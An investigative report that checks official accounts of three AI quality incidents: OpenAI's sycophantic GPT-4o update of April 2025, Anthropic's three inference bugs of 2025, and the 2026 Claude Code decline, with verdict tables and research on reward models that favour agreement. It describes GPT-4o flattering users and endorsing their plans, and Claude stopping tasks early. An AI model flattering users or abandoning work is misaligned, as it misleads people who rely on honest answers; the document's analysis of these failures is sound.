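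OpenAI's description of the model it restored also needs correcting, because that model was reportedly sycophantic too. In both posts the company said that users now had an earlier version that was "more balanced", which was probably true compared with HH. But while OpenAI was still working on fixes, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and HH was only the latest of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries include GG, the restored version, among the sycophantic ones, and explain that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The Journal's report in Mint also states that the March version "remained sycophantic".

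OpenAI had therefore gone back to a version that its own chief executive seems to have just called too sycophantic, and it didn't tell users this in either post. The comparison with HH may still well be accurate, but neither newspaper cites a side-by-side test of the two versions, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the difference was.

The third statement concerns why OpenAI launched HH. The company said that its A/B tests measured "usage patterns", among other things, and that it had launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Those signals may have included people returning more often, but OpenAI did not say so. According to the Times, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly "had become an important measuring stick" by April 2025. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company pays attention to returning users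 "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

The Times does not say that OpenAI launched HH to raise the return rate. The "performance metrics" that won could also include users' preferences and test scores. Later writers were less cautious. Psychiatric Times (2025) states that the update went live "because it would boost daily return rates", and The Decoder says management approved it "to prioritize engagement metrics". Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting supports a narrower conclusion, that HH had a higher return rate, that OpenAI cared about return rates, and that its explanation of the launch left this out.

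### Accident, choice and earlier warnings

Many people suspected from the start that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert wrote that they included a surprising number of respected people in AI, who thought OpenAI had reversed the change only because of the reaction. He disagreed and called the change a training and evaluation error. He had talked to people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories and reported that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

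The Times's reporting, published six months later, supports Lambert on the people who shape ChatGPT's tone, since they were the ones who objected to HH. It reflects much less well on the company as a whole. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial at the time. OpenAI could have trained the model to flatter by accident and then chosen to launch it using measurements that flattery improves.

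OpenAI's published rules for its models also support its claim that it did not intend the behaviour. Fortune quotes the Model Spec, which states that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". This is weak evidence, because a company can publish a rule and train against it, but none of the reporting suggests that anyone at OpenAI set out to break the rule. The claim needs qualifying mainly because, according to the Journal, some employees had warned that relying on user approval could go wrong, and the company carried on.

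OpenAI also said that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus", and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. The Times supports the first claim, reporting that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. But the company had more warning than its post suggests. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the behaviour "on our radar".

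In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI had also analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though heavy use might be as much a result of those troubles as a cause. The findings appeared online in March, a month before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

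### Whether OpenAI fixed the problem

OpenAI promised on 2 May to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. Outsiders can't see those checks, but they can test the resulting models. OpenAI says that GPT‑5, released in August 2025, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT‑5.2 was substantially safer than GPT‑4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT‑5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

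OpenAI's newer models improved, but it never fully repaired GPT‑4o, the one it had apologised for. It tried to retire GPT‑4o when GPT‑5 came out, restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry, and withdrew it on 13 February 2026. Publicly, the company said that few people still used the model. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm.

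### Experiments on approval and flattery

Concern about this kind of training predates ChatGPT. The Times traces the idea of "sycophant models" to a researcher writing in 2021. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an explanation that they arise when a model learns to exploit quirks in the people judging it instead of giving better answers.

Early experiments gave mixed evidence about where in training sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found it in models that had been through only the first stage of training, before anyone rated their answers. If that were true of all models, user feedback could strengthen sycophancy but would not be its origin. In 2023, however, the writer nostalgebraist could not reproduce the result on OpenAI's base models. The later stages of training are therefore the more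 likely source in OpenAI's case, although the models tested were older than GPT‑4o.

Approval can produce flattery only if the reward favours agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often it does in five reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people would prefer. The researchers gave each model a question in which the user added "I think the answer is" and then a suggestion. They counted how often a model that had been right without the suggestion switched to the user's wrong answer.

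| Reward model | Gave in on school maths | Gave in on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% |

A chatbot trained with the worst of these reward models would often get a higher reward for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. The researchers then tried to remove the bias by cancelling the part of each model's internal activity that separated agreement from disagreement. This reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's sycophancy rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on a third set of questions, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 75.6% to 88.7% on school maths. A developer that finds this bias in its reward model may therefore struggle to remove it.

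GPT‑4o praised people and endorsed their plans. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures something closer to this than wrong answers to exam questions, namely how far a model protects the user's self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises its results for 11 models, which protected the user's self-image more than humans did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of the benchmark's moral conflicts, the models sided with the user regardless of which party the user was. The datasets of human preferences that developers use for training also rewarded this kind of answer.

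*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers a dissenting view, based on openly published training data. It measures how far the examples in each dataset point along a direction in a model's internal activity that it links to sycophancy, with zero as the average. A set of maths exercises for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates ideal answers, scored +0.072, while a set of preference data about following instructions scored only +0.024. So preference data is not the only kind that points towards sycophancy on this measure, though such a score doesn't prove that a dataset made any model sycophantic. The measure may also be picking up an eager tone in the maths answers.

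On balance, these results make OpenAI's explanation plausible, since a reward that reflects what people like will often favour agreement. But none of them tests it. A test would require training two versions of the updated model that differ only in the ratings reward, and only OpenAI has the data to do that.

### What the lawsuits have produced so far

People who say GPT‑4o harmed them or their relatives dispute that its sycophancy was an accident. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT‑4o "specifically to encourage user engagement and engage in sycophantic conversations". The group's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company built it "to maximize engagement", and quotes as an admission OpenAI's statement that the model had skewed towards overly supportive answers. OpenAI made that statement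 on 29 April to describe a mistake, so quoting it adds no new evidence that the company meant to make the model sycophantic.

Most of these cases are also about GPT‑4o in general, which was available for well over a year, while HH, the version launched in April, was live for only a few days. The suits are therefore more likely to produce evidence about GG, and about how OpenAI trained the model over time, than about the April launch.

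In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 suits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, told the Journal that OpenAI "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people". OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued over his April 2025 suicide. OpenAI (2025) replied that their complaint used selective portions of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's selection. The reply doesn't address how OpenAI trained or launched the model.

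State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, alleging that the company had compressed months of safety testing into a week and that Altman had personally overruled staff who wanted more time. This allegation concerns the original launch of GPT‑4o in May 2024, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, so it has no direct bearing on OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before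 safety?* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

A copyright case gives some idea of what discovery could add. In September 2026, news organisations suing OpenAI made public several private remarks by its executives. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* quotes Turley as saying that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products like OpenAI's. Turley also oversaw the April update, though this remark has nothing to do with sycophancy. If the harm cases reach his messages from that month, they could settle what he knew about Model Behavior's objection and how much the return rate mattered. No internal document about the launch of HH seems to have become public yet.

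### Verdicts

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April and the rollback began on 28 April | Users' dated posts and employees' accounts fit | Confirmed |
| Staff changed the system prompt on the Sunday night | Pliny's copies of the prompt, in The Algorithmic Bridge, show the change | Confirmed |
| A new ratings reward, with other changes, weakened the primary reward | Hill and Valentino-DeVries relay OpenAI's own review; experiments make the claim plausible | Untested |
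| OpenAI did not intend the behaviour | No reporting suggests that it did, but Schechner and colleagues report earlier staff warnings about relying on user signals | Qualified |
| OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | Employees told the Times the same | Confirmed |
| Sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | Three employees describe a Slack channel about it | Qualified |
| OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users | Four employees say that HH also had a higher daily return rate, which OpenAI left out | Qualified |
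| The restored version was "more balanced" | Altman called "the last couple" of updates too sycophantic; Mint reports that the March version remained so | Qualified |
| Deeply personal use was not a primary focus | OpenAI wasn't searching chats for distress, but it had the March emails and its study with MIT | Qualified |
| OpenAI did not proactively announce the update | Altman announced it on X on the day | Contradicted |
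| Sycophancy tests will form part of launch checks | Later models do better in outside tests, but outsiders can't see the checks | Untested |

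## Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs in 2025

In August 2025, users began complaining that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and some accused the company of weakening the models to save money. In a technical report published on 17 September, Anthropic attributed the decline to three bugs in its inference infrastructure and denied the accusation. The report has more engineering detail than OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update and includes some code, but most of its figures come from server logs that only Anthropic holds.

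### Short requests on the wrong servers

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August a fault sent some short requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. According to Anthropic, this initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

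About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Anthropic first gave the figure in its report as 30% of "Claude Code users", which could have included subscribers who had sent nothing. It later amended the report to specify users who had made requests.

A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that 45 requests all reach the right servers is 0.992^45, or about 70%. That leaves a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted. This is only an illustration, not how Anthropic arrived at its figure. At the peak rate of 16%, two requests would give a 29% chance.

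In practice the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that a server that wrongly handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. This concentrates the bad answers among fewer users. In the extreme case, where all 45 requests belong to one session and go to the same server, the fault reaches only 0.8% of users, but each of them gets 45 bad answers. If the requests fall into nine sessions of five, it reaches about 7% of users, who usually get five bad answers each. Anthropic did not publish how many messages were misrouted per user, so its 30% could include both people who barely noticed and people who lost a day's work.

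Anthropic also didn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed these servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, some users were getting a different model under the same name, which is closer to what users suspected than "routing error" implies. Once the million-token service was open to customers, outsiders could have sent the same short prompts to both services and compared the answers, though this would have tested the servers only as they were that day.

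### Stray characters and a missing word

The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. According to the report, it affected the larger models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug affected how Claude chooses each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest, favouring the more likely ones. To find the most likely tokens quickly, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, where k is the number of tokens to find. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes how this works on TPUs. The software divides the candidates into buckets and takes the most likely from each, using enough buckets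 to find a target share of the true top k on average. If two of the top k fall into the same bucket, the software may miss one of them. But the single most likely token always ranks first in its bucket, so a correct approximation should never miss it.

For example, suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", there are five candidate tokens, and k is 3. The software puts "Paris" and "a" in one bucket, "the" in a second, and "Lyon" and "in" in a third. The probabilities below are invented.

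| Token | Model's probability | Chance with exact top-k | Chance with correct approximation | Chance with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 80% | 85% | 87% | 0% |
| the | 8% | 9% | 9% | 44% |
| a | 6% | 6% | 0% | 33% |
| Lyon | 4% | 0% | 4% | 22% |
| in | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correct approximation replaces "a" with "Lyon", which does little harm because the software will rarely pick either. In the last column, the faulty operation returns "a" from the first bucket instead of "Paris". The three remaining tokens together had only 18% of the original probability, but the software must pick one, so it now picks "Lyon" more than a fifth of the time. If it picks "the", Claude can still recover by writing "the city of Paris". Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes in this way.

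The fault had been hidden for months. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the likeliest token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could disagree about which token was likeliest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been masking a separate fault in approximate top-k. (The report gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of this change.)

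Anthropic traced that fault to XLA, the compiler that translates its code for TPUs. The fault appeared only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in the small model Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

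### The earlier status entries

Anthropic had posted about these problems on its status page before publishing the report. Other websites copied the entries at the time, so outsiders can compare the company's earlier and later statements. The copies show only what Anthropic said and when.

In an entry of 29 August, preserved in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, calculated this as 56.5 hours and thought it notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic blamed a "rollout of our inference stack". The entry's dates and models match the bug that produced Thai characters, although it also listed "lower intelligence" and trouble with tools as symptoms.

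The entry conflicts with the report on one point, the date the corruption ended. The report gives 28 August for both Opus models, but on 29 August Anthropic said it was still "in the process of rolling it back" for Opus 4. The entry is better evidence because Anthropic wrote it during the rollback, almost three weeks before the report.

If this was the same bug, Anthropic had undone the change on Opus 4.1 by 28 August but left it in place on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The report doesn't explain the delay. The next status entry, on 9 September, didn't cover the corruption on Sonnet 4. It described two other bugs, which, judging by their dates and models, were the routing error and the top-k fault.

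In the same entry, Anthropic said that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That day, the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) demanded the routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, the report supplied several of these. The phrase is too vague to disprove, but few readers would have guessed from it that the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour and nearly a third of active Claude Code users overall.

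In the entry, Anthropic also said it had rolled out a fix for the routing error. According to the report, the company began deploying the fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September, a day after the report came out. The status entry covered only Anthropic's own services, where the rollout may have finished before 16 September. Still, a customer who read on 9 September that the incident was over could have had requests misrouted for another week.

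### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Outsiders have the best chance of checking the compiler fault, because they can read the code around it. Anthropic published an image of a short program that triggers the fault on TPUs but gives the right answer on ordinary processors. According to notes in the source code of JAX, the open-source library that provides approximate top-k, only TPUs use the approximation, while other devices sort the whole list, which helps explain the difference. Running the program on an ordinary processor therefore gives the right answer, but can't show whether the compiler or some other part of the TPU software is at fault.

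Broune, who led software for an earlier generation of TPUs at Google, accepted Anthropic's diagnosis and wrote that the operation "evidently didn't receive as much testing as it needed". This is an informed opinion that doesn't test the diagnosis. Anthropic said it was working with the XLA team on a fix. A dated public fix, with a test that fails on the old compiler and passes on the new one, would confirm that the bug existed.

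Such a test can be simple, since the operation should always return the largest number it is given. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's published test printed its results without checking them automatically. He was surprised that the company's remedy was mostly to add more evaluations of the whole model.

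Neither Google nor Amazon appears to have published its own account of the bugs. Both might be able to check Anthropic's figures for the share of requests misrouted on their services, which were at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. InfoQ quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the downsides for Anthropic's customers, but he was commenting on Anthropic's report rather than confirming it.

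Users' examples are harder to interpret. Mason (2025) quotes an explanation that the same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, so one bad answer proves little. A Thai greeting in an English reply would be good evidence of the corruption bug, especially with a date and the full request. General complaints are much weaker evidence. For instance, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, which doesn't point clearly to any of the three bugs.

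Repeated tests by outsiders could have shown when the decline began, but no series of such tests covering August 2025 seems to have been made public. Outside tests might also have missed the decline, as Anthropic's own tests did. A comparison with other companies' cloud services could have helped with both the top-k fault and the corruption bug, since neither affected those services.

Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account for the rest, because only the company could establish how many requests went to the wrong servers, what the wrong TPU setting was, and which models ran the faulty code.

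### Whether infrastructure bugs alone were to blame

The report's strongest claim about the cause is "The problems our users reported were due to infrastructure bugs alone." The rest of the report shows that Anthropic had neither found a cause for every complaint nor ruled out every other kind of cause, and it needed to have done at least one of these to support the claim.

On 9 September, Anthropic stated without qualification that the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4. It later said only that it "believed" the bug could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests, and that it could not reproduce the bug on that model after what it called extensive investigation. The later wording reflects the evidence more accurately, and it makes Anthropic's claim that infrastructure bugs "alone" caused the reported problems harder to defend. Anthropic says the other two bugs did affect Sonnet 4, so they may explain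 most of the complaints about that model, but nobody has shown that they explain all of them.

There is a similar problem with Opus 4.1. On 9 September Anthropic was still monitoring reports that this model had got worse, but the only bug that the post-mortem links to it had ended on 28 August. The reports may have been about the few days when that bug was active, but Anthropic never said so, and it gave no cause for any complaints about the model in September.

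Anthropic also conceded that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its privacy rules limited how far engineers could check them. Some people probably got several poor responses by chance from a model that was working normally.

Claude had other faults too. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) records an outage of under two hours on 27 August, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025) records another of 45 minutes on 4 September. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had also had "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August". These faults don't contradict Anthropic's claim that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems users reported, since an outage is different from a bad answer and may itself come from an infrastructure bug. But a user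 whose session kept failing might well have reported that Claude had got worse. Anthropic had grounds to say that the three bugs it found explained many of the complaints, but its evidence didn't justify the word "alone".

### Whether Anthropic reduces quality when demand is high

Anthropic also wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This claim is about the company's decisions, and it could be false even if everything in the report about the bugs were true.

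Anthropic's wording about model quality changed within three weeks. On 29 August it said it often made changes to improve "efficiency and throughput", intending to keep quality the same. On 9 September it said "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read this as a direct answer to accusations of cost-cutting. The 17 September version left out "intentionally" and "other factors".

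Without "intentionally", the sentence is hard to reconcile with the report itself. Companies balance traffic across servers to manage load, and the load-balancing change of 29 August made many answers worse. Anthropic presumably meant that it never lowers quality on purpose for this reason. It also deliberately accepted small inaccuracies for speed by using approximate top-k, although it expected no effect on quality and used the method all the time, not only when servers were busy.

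Critics had no direct evidence that Anthropic lowered quality deliberately, but they could suggest a motive. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* noted that the decline overlapped with new limits on heavy Claude Code use from 28 August, and suggested that Anthropic might have done so to manage load and then lied about it. Underwood's remark about capacity makes that motive more plausible. But usage limits can manage load without making the model's answers worse, and the timing fits an accident just as well.

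An outsider could partly test the claim by running a black-box test every hour for several weeks and comparing busy and quiet periods. If quality fell at busy times, Anthropic would need to explain why, but the result wouldn't show that anyone had decided to lower quality, because a bug could have the same effect. The compiler fault, for example, appeared only at certain batch sizes, and servers often process more requests together when traffic is heavy. If quality stayed level, that would support the claim only for the weeks of the test.

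To test the decision itself, investigators would need records of which model and settings served each request, and the instructions engineers received when capacity ran short. A lawsuit's discovery process might produce these, or an employee who had managed capacity might describe them. Anthropic said "never", so a single documented order to serve a weaker model at peak times would contradict its claim.

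No such evidence had appeared by April 2026. That month, VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* reported that similar accusations "remain unproven" and that Anthropic employees denied them. But the company had by then acknowledged changing usage limits and Claude Code's default reasoning.

### Verdicts

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's answers got worse in August and early September | Users complained before Anthropic acknowledged a fault | Confirmed |
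| The corruption bug affected Opus 4 until 28 August | The status entry copied by IsDown shows Anthropic still undoing the change on 29 August | Contradicted |
| The routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (9 September) | Anthropic later gave figures of 16% in the worst hour and 30% of active Claude Code users | Qualified |
| Anthropic had rolled out the routing fix (9 September) | Its report has the rollout finishing between 16 and 18 September, depending on the platform | Qualified |
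| The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its peak | Only Anthropic has the full server logs | Untested |
| A wrong TPU setting caused the stray characters | Only Anthropic can inspect the setting | Untested |
| A compiler fault could drop the likeliest token | Anthropic published code that triggers it; Broune agrees but reports no test | Untested |
| The compiler fault affected Sonnet 4 (9 September) | Anthropic later said it could not reproduce the fault there | Qualified |
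| Infrastructure bugs "alone" caused the reported problems | Anthropic did not trace every complaint, and it admits that early ones resembled normal variation | Qualified |
| Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load | No internal records or systematic outside tests are public | Untested |
| New evaluations can better detect broken versions of Claude | Outsiders can't see the evaluations | Untested |

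## Anthropic's account of the 2026 decline in Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic again had to explain why Claude had got worse, this time in Claude Code. For the 2025 bugs, outsiders had little except complaints to compare with the company's figures. In 2026 they had an engineer's detailed logs, which were public three weeks before Anthropic's report of 23 April, and dated release notes for most of the period. These show that Anthropic gave the wrong end date for one of its three causes, and that much of the decline in the logs came before any of the three.

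### An engineer's logs

*An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint on 2 April on GitHub, where Claude Code's users report faults. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she posted it from the account StellarAccident, which reporters connected to her through a LinkedIn post. She wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. TechRadar quotes her as adding that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

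The analysis in the complaint used the logs of Ben Vanik, a developer who worked on it with Laurenzo, though news stories described it as hers. Vanik published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from his data. The analysis covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) and 17,871 thinking blocks (the passages in which Claude reasons before it acts).

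Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. Vanik had written a "stop hook", a script that made Claude continue if it tried to finish with a phrase like "good stopping point" or "should I continue?" The script was never triggered before 8 March, but was triggered 173 times between then and 25 March, about ten times a day.

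Vanik also wanted to know how much Claude was thinking, but in early March Claude Code stopped storing the thinking text on his computer. Each block of thinking still carried a signature, a string of characters. In 7,146 blocks that had kept their text, the length of the signature was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the text (0.971, where 1 is perfect), so he used signatures to estimate the length of the missing text. By his estimates, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month, a drop of 67%, and then to about 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

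### Weak points in the analysis

Some readers doubted the report because it was written by the model it criticises. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a long analysis by the developer of a set of add-ons for Claude Code, answers that Vanik built the scripts himself and that the counts are mechanical. This fairly defends the counts, but several of the conclusions drawn from them don't hold up.

The logs cover one person's work, and the way he worked changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. His "good" period also contains few edits, about 1,160 as implied by the published percentages, against nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Within that good period, reads per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 from one week to the next, a proportionally larger drop than the one in the headline finding.

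The stop-hook figure is even weaker evidence. Vanik added each phrase to the script after an incident in which Claude had used it. The script could not have caught anything before he wrote it, so the earlier count of zero means little unless he also ran it over his older sessions. The totals also disagree, since the daily counts add up to 176 and the published categories add up to 149.

The most dramatic claim is that Vanik's requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold between February and March, although he typed about the same number of prompts in each month. But the February request count is almost certainly incomplete, because it is only 1,498 for 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

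Several measures worsened together for weeks, so Claude was probably working less carefully for Vanik. His logs are much better evidence of this decline than of its cause.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on GitHub on 6 April and posted the same text on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking text changed only the display, not how much Claude thought. He added that Claude might have looked through transcripts without thinking text and wrongly concluded that no thinking had taken place.

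Vanik's estimates support Cherny's first point, since the median thinking block was about as long after Claude Code began hiding the text as just before. They also limit the second, because hiding the text can't explain a fall in February if the stored files contained all of it until 4 March.

Cherny explained that fall by pointing to two changes he said Anthropic had made "in Feb". On 9 February it introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think instead of working within a fixed budget. It also lowered the default for effort, the setting that controls how much Claude thinks, but Cherny dated this change to 3 March. By his dates, only adaptive thinking, of the two, could have contributed to the 67% drop.

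Vanik, posting as "noxa" in the Hacker News thread, rejected both explanations. He said he had seen shallow thinking for a month with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither change would explain his results, but he didn't say when he chose them. He also said thinking had fallen to about a tenth of its former depth, although his own estimates were about a quarter.

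He accused Anthropic of reducing thinking when its servers were busy. In the analysis, the gap between the best and worst hours did grow, from 2.6-fold before 8 March to nearly ninefold afterwards. However, the best hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 thinking blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the later gap is also about 2.6-fold.

### The three causes in Anthropic's report

Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and said the model and the servers running it were unaffected.

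The first was the switch on 4 March from high to medium default effort. At high effort, Opus 4.6 had sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic later called the switch "the wrong tradeoff".

The second cause was the bug of 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to discard earlier reasoning once after a long break, but the bug made it do so on every turn from then on. When a user sends a message, Claude Code also sends the conversation so far. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again. The cache expires if the user is away for long enough, which makes the next message expensive. Discarding earlier reasoning that one time would have reduced the cost.

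A user might return from lunch and ask Claude to finish moving a program to a new database. Claude can see that it left one table alone, but not its reason, which was that another program still depends on that table. It may then treat the omission as a mistake and move the table. If the user sends a correction while Claude is still working, Claude also loses its reasoning about the current step.

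The faulty code passed human and automated review. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed thinking hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

The third cause was an instruction to keep answers short, in force from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic reported a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It didn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or make clear whether it meant 3% or three percentage points.

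Only the first of these was plainly a deliberate trade-off. The caching bug was an accident, although the change would have discarded some of Claude's reasoning once even if it had worked as intended. The brevity instruction was a deliberate change with an unforeseen effect. Anthropic had some reason to expect a problem even though its tests found none, since it wrote in the same report that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems".

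### Comparing the dates

The table sets Vanik's weekly figures beside the changes that Anthropic or its staff acknowledged.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Acknowledged changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | None |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | None |
| 23 February | 3.2 | None |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort (4 March), hidden thinking text (from 5 March), shorter cache lifetime (6 March) |
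| 9 March | 2.2 | None |
| 16 March | 1.7 | None |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that discards earlier thinking (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | None |

About two-thirds of the fall between the first and last rows came before March, and none of Anthropic's three causes can explain that part. Anthropic may not have meant its report to cover it, because it described complaints from "the past month" and said it had begun investigating in early March. But Laurenzo, who made the most detailed public complaint, blamed changes in February.

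The lower default effort would fit the further decline in March if Vanik was using the default, but he says he wasn't. His estimates of thinking length don't show another drop after 4 March. The bug came too late to cause any of the stop-hook interventions, which ended on 25 March, but it may have contributed to the problems in the last week of his data. From 24 March to 1 April he interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, nearly twice as often as in mid-March. His logs end before the brevity instruction began.

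Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also lists faults that the report leaves out. It records a fix on 2 April for an error that could lose conversation history when a user resumed a session, and one on 10 April for lost context in large resumed sessions. Either fault could have made Claude seem forgetful. The 10 April entry doesn't list the fix for the bug that discarded thinking, so readers can't use it to confirm when Anthropic fixed that bug.

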